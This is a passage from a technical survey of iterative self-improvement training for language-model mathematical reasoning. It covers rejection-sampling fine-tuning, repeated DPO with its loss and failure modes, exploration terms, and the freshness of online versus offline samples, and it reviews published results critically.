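where n is the number of solutions selected for a problem, n′ the number of distinct correct ones among them, and n* the number wanted, which was 6 in the mathematics experiments. Selecting 2 solutions, both correct, scores 0.33 because there are too few. Selecting 64 of which 16 are correct scores 0.25 because too many are wrong. Selecting 8 with 6 correct scores 0.75.

The procedure set the temperature to 0.5 in the first round and mostly to 1.0 or 1.1 from the fourth round on. A weak model needs a low temperature to produce correct solutions, but as it improves it needs more randomness to avoid repeating itself. On MATH, accuracy was 27.8% with the adjustments, 23.2% with the default fixed settings, and 18.2% with the final settings used from the start. On GSM8K, the adjustments raised accuracy from 46.8% to 53.8%, a gain of about five standard errors.

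With Llama 3.1 8B, B-STaR's lead over the best alternative shrank to 1.0 point on MATH and 1.4 on GSM8K, differences that could be due to chance. Koh and colleagues also found that B-STaR without the process reward model scored below plain STaR on three non-mathematical tests, although they caution that the full version might do much better. Falling variety is a plausible cause of the plateau, but adjusting the temperature has not reliably removed the plateau.

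### Gains that hide losses elsewhere

Accuracy on the training task can rise while other abilities decline. In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on the models' own correct solutions. The models then did better on new problems of the kind they had trained on, but noticeably worse on reasoning tasks from outside the training set.

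Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to memorization. They estimated how much each layer of a small Qwen model matters for mathematics by calculating how much the model's error would change if that layer's weights were removed. The early and late layers mattered most, but self-training had changed the middle layers most. In Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had trained on 700 billion tokens of real data, the largest changes were in the early and late layers. This comparison is weak evidence of memorization at best, because the two models differ in much more than the source of their data, and a large change in a layer does not show that the layer has memorized anything.

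Their remedy is to average the trained model's weights with the original model's after every round, which limits how far the model can drift. Restarting from the original model also limits drift, which may be why Singh and colleagues saw no major losses on 23 varied reasoning tasks after ReST-EM. Other losses don't show up in accuracy. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answer is correct.

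### When the loop sustains itself

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, explain mathematically why the loop can keep going and why it ends. They start by noting that, with unlimited samples and a perfect fit, the fine-tuned model would produce only correct solutions after a single round, as long as the initial model had some chance of solving every problem. Real training needs several rounds because each one supplies only a limited number of solutions to learn from.

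Suppose that each round draws n questions, with one attempt per question, and that the model's current accuracy is x. It then produces about n × x correct solutions. Leaving out a small correction for chance, Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the next round's accuracy is at least

F(x) = 1 − γ − a/√(n × x)

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average, and a is a constant that depends on the model and the task. A more accurate model has more solutions accepted, which makes the last term smaller and raises the guaranteed accuracy for the next round.

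With γ = 0.05, a = 10 and n = 2,500, a model that starts at 30% has a guaranteed accuracy of 58% after one round, 69% after two and 71% after three, before the guarantee levels off just above 71%. Extra solutions help less and less because of the square root in the formula. A model that starts at 4% gets no useful guarantee because it has too few solutions to learn from, and one that starts at 80% is already above the level where the guarantee settles. With four times as many questions per round, the guarantee levels off at 84%.

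The formula gives a minimum, so its levelling off does not prove that real accuracy must level off. Liu and colleagues therefore tested its predictions. The table gives accuracy before training and after three rounds on GSM8K and on an easy selection from DeepMind Mathematics, a large collection of school-type problems:

| Model | GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics, easy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% → 2.7% | 18.9% → 36.1% |
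| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% → 30.7% | 85.1% → 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% → 43.8% | 97.9% → 96.7% |

As predicted, the loop did not help when almost all the problems were too hard or already solved. Qwen3-8B lost 4.1 points on GSM8K with a budget of 600 questions per round but gained 3.2 with 2,400, and the gain rose to 5.3 points when the team allowed up to 16 attempts per question. A plateau in this kind of training may therefore come from too small a budget. The GSM8K scores are oddly low, though, since the older Mistral-7B reached 36.6% in Zeng and colleagues' tests before any self-training. The gains on GSM8K also shrank from round to round. Qwen3-32B gained 2.9 points in the first round, 1.6 in the second and 0.7 in the third, although Qwen3-8B slowed only slightly. On a synthetic task about shortest paths in graphs, improvement often slowed after the second round, and accuracy began to level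 off well below 100%.

The same reasoning suggests training on easy problems first, because this raises accuracy and so increases the number of solutions accepted at the next level. Liu and colleagues compared this with training on an equal mixture of all levels in every round, using the same number of questions. In their analysis, the easy-to-hard order is provably better if there are enough questions, the model starts with sufficient accuracy, and the steps in difficulty are moderate and consistent. If the steps are too small, the order hardly matters, and if they are too large, the model solves too few problems at the next level. In the shortest-path task, the easy-to-hard order usually did better once each round had 2,000 to 3,000 questions.

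Results on ten types of problem from DeepMind Mathematics were less consistent. A strict order, with only easy problems in the first round, medium ones in the second and hard ones in the third, beat the mixture on six types and lost on four. The differences ranged from a gain of 10.6 points to a loss of 6.6. Partial ordering, which keeps some problems of every level in each round, did better than the strict order on nine of the ten types. This comparison somewhat favours ordering, because the team left out types of problem on which the order made little difference.

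## Repeated preference training on right and wrong solutions

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards wrong attempts, which are nearly all of what the model generates on a hard problem. Preference training with DPO uses both right and wrong attempts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train language models on human judgements of which response is better. For problems with known answers, an answer key replaces those judgements.

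### The DPO loss

For a correct solution y⁺ and a wrong solution y⁻ to the same problem, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

where

Δ⁺ = log π(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁺)

Δ⁻ = log π(y⁻) − log π_ref(y⁻)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy usually made at the start of the round. Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ measure how much training has changed the log-probability of each solution. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the new model stays to the reference. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss.

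Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss from a reinforcement learning objective in which a model should earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference. The best policy for that objective multiplies each solution's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β × Δ plus a constant that is the same for every solution to a given problem. The constant cancels when DPO compares two solutions to the same problem, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

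Suppose that β is 0.1 and that both solutions start with a log-probability of −80. Before training, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the correct solution's log-probability to −78 and lowers the wrong one's to −88, so Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = 2 + 8 = 10, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The pair's weight in the gradient, β × σ(−β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), also falls by almost half, from 0.05 to 0.027. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model does not yet separate well.

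### From attempts to pairs

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied DPO in rounds to Llama-2-70B-Chat, an older model from Meta. The model made 30 attempts at each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. The team checked the answers to sort the attempts into a correct list and a wrong list. It then paired correct attempts with wrong ones in list order, restarting the shorter list when it ran out, until each problem had 10 pairs.

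If either list is empty, the problem yields no pairs. With 30 attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 26% chance of producing both right and wrong solutions, as does one that it solves 99% of the time. Preference training therefore loses many of the hardest and easiest problems, and more problems become too easy as the model improves.

On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of preference pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer gave any wrong answers to many of the questions. The team had raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the third round, partly to get more wrong answers. On GSM8K, it kept the hardest problems in the training data by adding the human-written solution to each problem's list of correct solutions.

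### How the correct solution can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. In the example, training could instead have lowered the log-probability of the correct solution from −80 to −85 and that of the wrong one to −95. The difference would still be 10 and the loss 0.31, but the correct solution would be about 150 times less likely than before. The lost probability goes to other outputs, and the loss does not ensure that these are correct. In experiments with a small model and chat data, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the lost probability went mostly to outputs the model already favoured.

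Mathematical solutions are especially prone to this problem. A right and a wrong solution often share equations, symbols and many intermediate results. If they open with the same words, the gradients for that opening cancel, so the pair provides no training signal for it. Steps that recur after the solutions diverge have similar but not identical gradients, so lowering the probability of the wrong solution also lowers the probability of useful steps in the correct one.

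*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured this conflict, known as gradient entanglement. The updates from preferred and rejected responses opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on film reviews or chat. Wrong mathematical solutions also had consistently larger gradients than correct ones, so lowering the probability of wrong solutions tends to outweigh raising the probability of correct ones. In long runs with a related offline method, which rewards correct solutions and penalizes wrong ones without pairing them, correct and wrong solutions both became steadily less likely, and accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps.

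Reusing old pairs is also a problem because the current model may no longer make the errors in them. With the old reference model, such a pair already has a large margin and contributes little. But if the trainer resets the reference to the current model, both Δ values return to 0 and the pair regains its full weight of 0.05, even if the model no longer makes the error. Generating new pairs for each round avoids this, and semi-online DPO generates them more often.

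### Adding an imitation loss

Pang and colleagues add a second term that rewards the model for making the correct solution likely in absolute terms:

total loss = DPO loss − α × log π(y⁺) / length of y⁺

They set α to 1. Dividing by length stops long solutions from dominating. If the correct solution's log-probability falls from −80 to −85, the new term rises, so it penalizes the model for lowering the log-probabilities of both solutions.

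In their tests, one round of training on the same GSM8K pairs brought accuracy to 61.8% with plain DPO and 73.1% with the combined loss. On MATH, accuracy was 12.5% before training, 12.4% after plain DPO, and 17.7% after training with the combined loss. The log-probability of the correct GSM8K solutions fell during training with plain DPO and rose with the combined loss.

Training only to imitate the correct solutions gave 65.2% on GSM8K, about 8 points less than training that also contrasted them with wrong solutions. It also made the wrong solutions more likely, almost as likely as the correct ones.

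Later results are less favourable to this remedy. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models that run code while solving problems. They found that the imitation term helped only if the starting model had not been fine-tuned enough, and otherwise made results worse. In Oh and colleagues' comparison on seven mathematics tests, adding the term lowered the average for Qwen3-4B-Base from 47.9% to 45.3% and barely changed the averages for two other models. STILL-2 included four DPO versions, two with an imitation term, but these were too few and their results too noisy to show whether the term helps.

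Oh and colleagues weaken the harmful gradients directly. Their method predicts where training is heading by extrapolating the change from the reference model to the current one. If it predicts that a wrong solution will soon be unlikely, it reduces that solution's penalty before the penalty also makes steps shared with right solutions less likely. With this correction, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.8%, compared with 46.3% for the same offline method without it. Correcting only the wrong solutions gave 47.9%, and correcting only the right ones made the model collapse to 18.6%.

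All of this training used attempts the starting model had generated beforehand. It reached 73% on MATH-500 in about 3 hours, including the time to generate the attempts, while DAPO, an online method derived from GRPO, needed about 17 hours on the same hardware. For this model and training set, offline learning did about as well as online learning once the update was better designed.

### Gains from round to round

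Pang and colleagues ran four rounds on GSM8K, each with new pairs from the latest model, which also served as the new reference:

| Round | Accuracy | Gain in points | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.6% | – | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 17.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 4.9 | 18% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 3.1 | 14% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 0.5 | 3% |

The last column shows that having fewer errors left to fix explains only part of the slowdown. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the third gain is probably real but the fourth could be chance. Gains also shrank over three rounds on the other tests. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 84.8%, 86.2% and 86.7% on ARC's harder questions, and from 12.5% to 17.7%, 19.9% and 20.8% on MATH.

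A second round of training improved accuracy more than adding pairs from the starting model. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round reached 78.0%. This suggests that new pairs from the updated model help, but the second round also used a new reference model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new pairs.

Pang and colleagues suspect that the gains stopped because every round used the same problems. GSM8K still supplied 55,000 to 60,000 preference pairs per round, so a shortage of pairs cannot be the whole explanation, but their quality may have declined. In rounds 3 and 4, the model sampled its attempts at a temperature of 1.3, whereas in the test it always chose the most likely token. Some of the errors in the later pairs may therefore have been ones it would not have made in the test.

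### Higher accuracy, less variety

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked at what else changes while accuracy rises. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for five rounds on each of four tasks: everyday knowledge, GSM8K, MATH and programming. The first round always fine-tuned the model on the dataset's own solutions. The later rounds used imitation, DPO or the two in alternation. Accuracy generally rose and then flattened or dipped after four or five rounds. Mistral-7B's best results were:

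| Training after the first round | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 13.9% |
| Imitation | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| DPO | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| Alternating | 72.8% | 17.6% |

They suggest using DPO, either alone or alternating with imitation, if more than half of the model's sampled answers are already correct, and imitation alone otherwise. Mistral-7B on MATH is an exception in their results, because alternating worked best even though the model solved only about one problem in seven.

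They also collected the problems that Mistral-7B failed after the first round and solved later. When the first-round model made 64 attempts at each problem, it solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that later rounds mostly taught the model to choose correct answers it could already produce. This is reasonable evidence for mathematics but weak evidence for the everyday-knowledge task. That task is multiple choice, so 64 random guesses would almost always include the right option. The selection also favours borderline problems, which are the most likely to change from wrong to right after a small change in the model.

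The model's answers became less varied under all three methods, whether variety was measured by word sequences, by meaning or by the equations in its solutions. DPO preserved variety of meaning slightly better than imitation did.

Wu, Li and Liu tested transfer by training on GSM8K and evaluating on algebra problems from MATH at five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell markedly with imitation and with alternating training, but rose with DPO. They still count the DPO result as a partial regression because the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. But they measure this gap as a share of accuracy on the easiest level, so it can widen even when accuracy falls on neither level. For example, if accuracy rises from 30% to 45% on the easiest level and stays at 5% on the hardest, the gap grows from 83% to 89%. The evidence that DPO reduces variety is therefore stronger than the evidence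 that it reduces transfer.

### Results close to reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence for preference training comes from *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with six rounds of DPO on about 8,000 MATH problems, using only the answer key to pair right solutions with wrong ones. The model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Four models trained from the same starting point with online reinforcement learning averaged between 43.7% and 48.7%.

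The DPO run took about a day on four A800 graphics processors, or about 4 processor-days. Two of the reinforcement learning runs took 8 and 48 processor-days, the longer one on faster chips. The model's average on five tests outside the training subject, including programming and reading, also rose from 46.0% to 51.4%, mostly because of better programming.

The mathematics average is less precise than it looks because AIME 2024, with 30 problems, and AMC 2023, with 40, count as much as larger tests. With one answer per problem, these two tests alone give the average a standard error of more than 2 points. The DPO model had the highest AMC score, 67.5%, but on the larger MATH-500 it scored 74.8%, below all four reinforcement learning models. Without AMC, its average is 43.4%, still within the others' range of 40.9% to 46.4%.

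The choice of model also limits what the result shows. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score rose by 21 points when it was trained with random rewards, so its scores on older tests are a poor measure of what a training method adds. One round of DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on four tests from 25.4% to at most 26.5%.

In a separate experiment, Tu and colleagues improved the solving model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a process reward model together. The reward model chose the solver's preference pairs, scoring each solution by its weakest step. After each round, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 marked new solutions step by step, and the reward model trained on these marks. The solver's average on four tests rose from 56.7% to 62.7%, then 64.0%, then 65.8%, and the reward model's score for finding faulty steps rose from 73.6 to 80.0.

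Each round used about 7,500 judgements from a stronger model, so this was not pure self-improvement. The reward model improved almost entirely on GSM8K and MATH problems. On two sets of olympiad-level problems, its score hardly changed (73.0 to 73.6 and 81.8 to 81.5). For choosing pairs in a single round, it did about as well as the answer key (62.8% against 63.0%), and a version that also used high-scoring wrong answers reached 64.0%.

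DPO, which takes less compute, also levelled off. At a fixed sampling temperature of 0.7, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 44.5% after round 3, then 44.6%, 44.3%, 46.2% and 45.5% after rounds 4 to 7. With the temperature raised to 1.0 for rounds 4 and 5 and to 1.2 for rounds 6 and 7, it scored 44.7%, 46.5%, 48.2% and 47.6% after those four rounds. More varied attempts may therefore have raised the plateau by about 2 points, which is roughly the size of the standard error. Tu and colleagues expect DPO to lack exploration in longer training, but they did not run it beyond seven rounds.

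### An exploration term

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) build exploration into the loss in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*. Their method, EDO, samples solutions from the previous round's model and adds to the DPO loss

α × β × average of [log π(y) − log π_previous(y)]

where α is the strength of the new term. Minimizing it makes the previous model's typical solutions less likely, which frees probability for others. The term acts on right and wrong solutions alike, so it works against the imitation loss, which makes correct solutions more likely. The DPO part of the loss still favours correct solutions and keeps the model near the reference.

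The table compares EDO with ETO, an earlier form of repeated DPO. The s1K questions come from difficult competitions. In the voting columns, the model answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts.

| Starting model and test | ETO, one answer | EDO, one answer | ETO, voting | EDO, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, s1K | 37.0% | 36.9% | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, s1K | 17.7% | 18.7% | 26.7% | 28.6% |
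| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 73.2% | 73.0% | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 81.5% | 81.5% | 89.2% | 88.9% |

With a single answer, EDO was ahead in only one of the four comparisons, although Li and colleagues describe it as consistently better. With voting, it was ahead in three, by 1.2 to 1.9 points. A method that adds variety should do better with voting, because voting benefits from different routes to the same answer. The s1K test has 1,000 questions and a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither of the two s1K gains is conclusive on its own. On five mathematics tests outside the training data, the average advantage with voting was 0.8 points for the Qwen model and 1.1 for the Llama model.

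The measured increase in variety was modest, with the share of distinct four-word sequences on s1K rising by 5.2%. On MATH, ETO lost 0.8 points after its second round, while EDO kept improving through all three rounds. Repeated DPO in the other experiments usually levelled off between the third and fifth rounds, so three rounds are too few to show whether EDO avoids the plateau.

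## How fresh the training samples need to be

In repeated DPO, the model changes during each round, so the attempts it trains on go out of date. If this causes the plateau, updating the model that generates the attempts more often, with everything else unchanged, should raise the plateau.

### Refreshing every hundred updates

Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, came close to testing the effect of freshness in isolation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on about 257,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers from the NuminaMath collection. Each update used 64 problems. For each problem, DPO compared a randomly chosen correct attempt with a randomly chosen wrong one. One DPO run was offline, and the others refreshed the model that generated the attempts after every 100 updates, every 10 or every one. Another online run used GRPO.

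| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

On MATH-500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points, a little over half of online DPO's 11.3. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates closed that whole gap, and closed 2.9 points of the 3.2-point gap on the NuminaMath test. This agrees with STILL-3's better results on on-policy samples, but it also suggests that the samples need not come from the latest model.

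The NuminaMath test has 1,980 problems. With one answer per problem, the standard error is about 1.1 points for a score near 39% and about 1.6 points for the difference between two independent scores. The team tested the models on the same problems and averaged 50 answers per problem, which reduces the error in the difference. The gap between offline and online DPO is therefore probably real, while the differences among the four refreshed runs could be due to chance. Repeated answers do not show how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the training.

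The choice of loss mattered much less than refreshing the training samples. Online DPO and GRPO finished within a point of each other on all three tests. Averaging the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct and a wrong attempt made no substantial difference, nor did combining that loss with GRPO's. Adding an imitation term did not help either, which the team attributes to correct solutions not becoming much less likely in these runs. Sampling more attempts per problem helped GRPO only up to a point. Its MATH-500 score was 55.7% with 4 attempts, 58.1% with 8 and 57.6% with 12.

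Refreshing every 100 updates is still frequent compared with training in rounds. At 64 problems per update, the model generates new attempts after every 6,400 problems, whereas one pass through the whole training set would take about 4,000 updates. Pang and colleagues had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round on GSM8K, which would take about 900 updates at this batch size. The Meta experiment tested no interval between 100 updates and never refreshing, so it does not show how much performance would be lost with rounds of that length.

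### The reference model changed too

The offline DPO run also kept the starting model as its reference throughout, while the semi-online and online runs updated the reference along with the generating model. DPO penalizes distance from the reference, so a model with an updated reference can move further from where it started. Some of the apparent gain from fresh attempts may come from updating the reference instead.

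The team's other runs only partly separate the two effects. When they trained online with a fixed reference, the model's responses could become far too short, and accuracy on validation problems fell. Short responses were more likely to be correct than long ones at the start of training, which may have set off the collapse. Fresh attempts alone were therefore not enough to keep training on mathematics stable with these settings.

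A parallel experiment on chat requests gives more direct evidence that fresh samples help, because every DPO run kept its reference fixed. On ArenaHard, with GPT-4o judging the responses, offline DPO scored 38.2 and online DPO 50.4. Refreshing every 5 updates gave 49.8, and every 10 updates gave 43.0. The team found an interval of 100 too unstable here. With only 1,000 training requests, 100 updates would have meant about three passes through the set. How old the samples can be therefore depends on the task and the training set. The mathematics experiment lacks an offline control run that updates its reference every 100 updates but keeps the old attempts.

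Refreshing the training samples did not preserve variety, as the model's choice of the next token became much less random in all the semi-online and online runs on mathematics. The offline run showed no such drop, but the team measured randomness on stored attempts from the starting model, which would not reveal a change in the trained model. Adding a term to the loss that rewards randomness did not reliably keep randomness stable. If falling variety contributes to the plateau, using fresher attempts does not remove that cause.

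The practical advantage of semi-online training is that separate machines can generate the attempts for many updates in parallel between refreshes, without waiting for the trainer. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this advantage but do not measure it. They also tested only one starting model and limited its responses to 2,048 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models write on hard problems.

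### A gap that grows during training

In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* compared offline and online rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The two performed about equally well on GSM8K and MATH early in training, but the online version later pulled clearly ahead. The DeepSeek team explains that the current model hardly differs from the starting model at first, so both versions train on nearly the same samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses no reference model, so a change of reference model cannot explain the result.

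The same paper tested repeated rounds of GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. A learned reward model scored the attempts, and between rounds the team retrained it on the policy's new attempts, mixed with 10% older data. Repeated rounds raised accuracy, with most of the improvement in the first. Gains can therefore shrink in online training too, although two rounds are too few to establish a plateau.

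### Other explanations for the online advantage

Fresh attempts may also help because they are more varied or better than stored ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations one by one in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using summarization and chat tasks, which have no answer key. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced human judges, and a smaller preference model trained on its judgements graded the online attempts. The policies had 770 million parameters and were trained with a loss closely related to DPO.

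Tang and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from the starting model, measured by how much their output probabilities had changed. At equal distance, online training generally produced better responses than offline training on all four datasets. It also reached a higher peak, though the difference was small on two of the datasets. Online training used more computing time, which this comparison does not control for.

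To test variety, the team saved every pair from an online run. Training a second model on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs, so the second model saw the same responses, but many came from a much earlier or later stage of the policy than the one it had reached. On three of the four datasets, this did little better than ordinary offline training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits Meta's finding that attempts can be somewhat old, but more shuffling lowered performance markedly.

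Offline training on pairs of responses from the finished online model improved the starting model only slightly and did not close the gap, even though those responses were far better than the starting model's own. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. Offline training apparently requires examples close to what the model already writes, even if they are worse.

The offline models were better than the online ones at picking the preferred response from a stored pair, with 60% to 70% accuracy against roughly 50% or less, yet they wrote worse responses. This counts against a third possible explanation, that offline training produces a poor judge of responses. Increasing the policy size to as much as 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly and did not close it.

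The type of loss mattered more. When the team trained models only to imitate the better response in each pair, online training still did better than offline training on most datasets, but the shuffled online pairs now worked about as well as online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of the worse responses. Old correct solutions are still correct, but the model may have stopped making its old mistakes. This gives some support to methods like STILL-2's, which pool explored solutions and imitate them, although a changing policy must first generate a pool as varied as the one in this experiment.

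Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute part of repeated DPO's advantage to the separate preference model it uses to label new responses. Offline DPO has no such model and learns preferences only through the policy. In their chat experiments, an offline method that learned from the preference model's probabilities performed about as well as repeated DPO and cut training time by about 42%. This explanation cannot account for the results from Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs, because a preference model had labelled those too. It also doesn't apply to Meta's mathematics runs, where the same kind of answer check labelled both the offline and online attempts.

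### Why a fixed collection can miss new errors

Suppose a model drops a minus sign in 40% of its attempts at a problem and misuses a formula in 1%. Training on a stored collection of these attempts may eliminate the sign error but shift much of its probability to the formula error, which could rise to 30%. Only about 1 in 100 stored attempts would contain the formula error, so they would provide almost no signal against it, while about 30 in 100 new attempts would contain it.

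Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, formalize this reasoning in two theorems. They consider one problem with a single best response and n worse ones. In each of M rounds, the trainer draws two different responses, labels the better one and trains until the preference loss is zero. With DPO, the loss approaches zero only as the ratio of the worse response's probability to the better one's becomes infinitely small compared with the same ratio under the reference model.

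The first theorem covers a fixed source of responses. Suppose that this source produces a certain bad response with probability at most ε on either draw, while the policy gives it a probability of at least c at some point in training. Then, with probability at least

1 − 2εM

there is a policy that has zero loss in every round but gives the best response a probability of at most 1 − c. With ε = 0.0001, M = 1,000 and c = 0.9, the chance is at least 80% that zero loss is compatible with choosing the best response no more than 10% of the time. The reason is that the bad response probably never appears in the collection, so the loss places no restriction on it.

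The second theorem covers responses sampled from the latest policy. If M is greater than n + 1, every policy with zero loss in all rounds assigns probability 1 to the best response. Intuitively, a bad response that the policy still produces can appear in a later pair, and each pair rules out its losing response.

The first theorem proves only that offline training can fail. A policy with zero loss whose most likely response is bad may exist without training ever reaching it, and the bound weakens as the collection grows. The online guarantee also depends on unrealistic conditions. A mathematics problem has too many possible wrong solutions for any trainer to run n + 1 rounds, and real training does not bring the loss to exactly zero. The theorems explain why fresh attempts can help but give little indication of how fresh they must be.

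### Offline learning after distillation

The best scores for purely offline reinforcement learning come from Peng Cheng Laboratory in China. In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 666,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of DeepSeek-R1. They then selected 6,068 difficult problems and had the trained model attempt each one eight times. Another language model marked the attempts against known answers. The team discarded problems whose attempts were all correct or all wrong, as well as very long correct attempts, which left about 14,500 correct and 15,700 wrong attempts.

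The model trained on this fixed collection for 800 updates, or a little over three passes. The update maximizes the sum, over all attempts, of

R × (geometric mean of the attempt's token probabilities)

where R is 1 for a correct attempt and −1 for a wrong one. The geometric mean stops long attempts from receiving tiny weights merely because they multiply more probabilities together. It also reduces the weight of a wrong attempt as the model becomes less likely to produce it, which gives some protection against penalizing old mistakes forever.

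Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Each score averages 32 answers per question, so random variation between answers gives each difference a standard error of at most about 1.6 points. The 2024 gain is therefore probably real for those 30 questions, but the 2025 gain could be chance. The team found neither exam in its distilled solutions, but the 2024 questions were on the web before Qwen2.5 was released. The average response also became 36% longer on AIME 2024 and 53% longer on AIME 2025, so part of the improvement may come from more computation at test time.

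These results show that an offline stage can improve an already strong model, but not that offline learning can replace exploration. The long reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1-0528, part of a series that DeepSeek had trained with online reinforcement learning. That model still scored slightly higher on both exams (91.4% and 87.5%). Lu and colleagues ran no online training from the same starting point, so there is no matched comparison of accuracy or computing time. They acknowledge that the best solutions in the fixed collection generally limit offline learning, which they recommend for models that already perform well.

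### Offline learning without distillation

Oh and colleagues provide a better-controlled case with Future Policy Approximation, their method of predicting where training is heading. It adds a prediction to the same update that Lu and colleagues used. Where that update weights an attempt by its probability under the current policy π, the new method uses a predicted policy:

π_predicted ∝ π^(1 + λ) / π_ref^λ

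The exponent λ sets how far ahead the method predicts token probabilities. Suppose two possible next tokens each had a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and now have 0.4 and 0.6. With λ = 2, the predicted probabilities are about 0.23 and 0.77. If the less likely token belongs to a wrong solution, the method already reduces the penalty on it.

The prediction was quite accurate in the case they checked. They compared the policies from one training run after 5,000 and 20,000 updates. The divergence between the two was 12.69, but it fell to 0.67 when they extrapolated the earlier policy with λ = 2.

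All three starting models improved more with the prediction than without it. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | Lu and colleagues' update | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8% | 47.9% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6% | 45.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |

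Over three repeats of the training with Qwen3-4B-Base, the average scores were 47.0% for DPO, 46.7% for the plain update and 50.9% for the update with the prediction. The plain update was no better than DPO on this model, which suggests that PCL-Reasoner's high scores come mainly from its starting point. On three programming tests, the prediction added less than a point for Qwen3-4B-Base.

Unlike PCL-Reasoner, Qwen3-4B-Base had not gone through distillation of long solutions or online reinforcement learning after its initial training. The offline method took 3 hours, compared with 17 for DAPO, on the same MATH problems and the same two processors, so it needed less computing by this measure.

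The comparison covers only one model and MATH-500. It measures the time needed to reach about 73%, so it does not show whether online training would have finished higher with more time. Oh and colleagues searched for good settings for the offline methods but list only one configuration each for GRPO and DAPO. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens here too. The method reduces the harm from stale mistakes, but it cannot supply examples of mistakes that appear only later, so it leaves open the problem in Xie and colleagues' first theorem.

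This result is compatible with Meta's. Plain offline DPO fell well short of online training in Meta's experiment, but here an offline update designed for stale attempts matched online training. Offline scores are therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn from stored attempts, because a weak update can fail to make good use of them.

### DPO and GRPO over two rounds

Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, compare the two methods over successive rounds of training on 6,945 programming problems. For DPO, the model made 30 attempts at each problem at the start of a round and then trained on the resulting pairs. GRPO generated new attempts throughout. The scores are averages over six programming tests:

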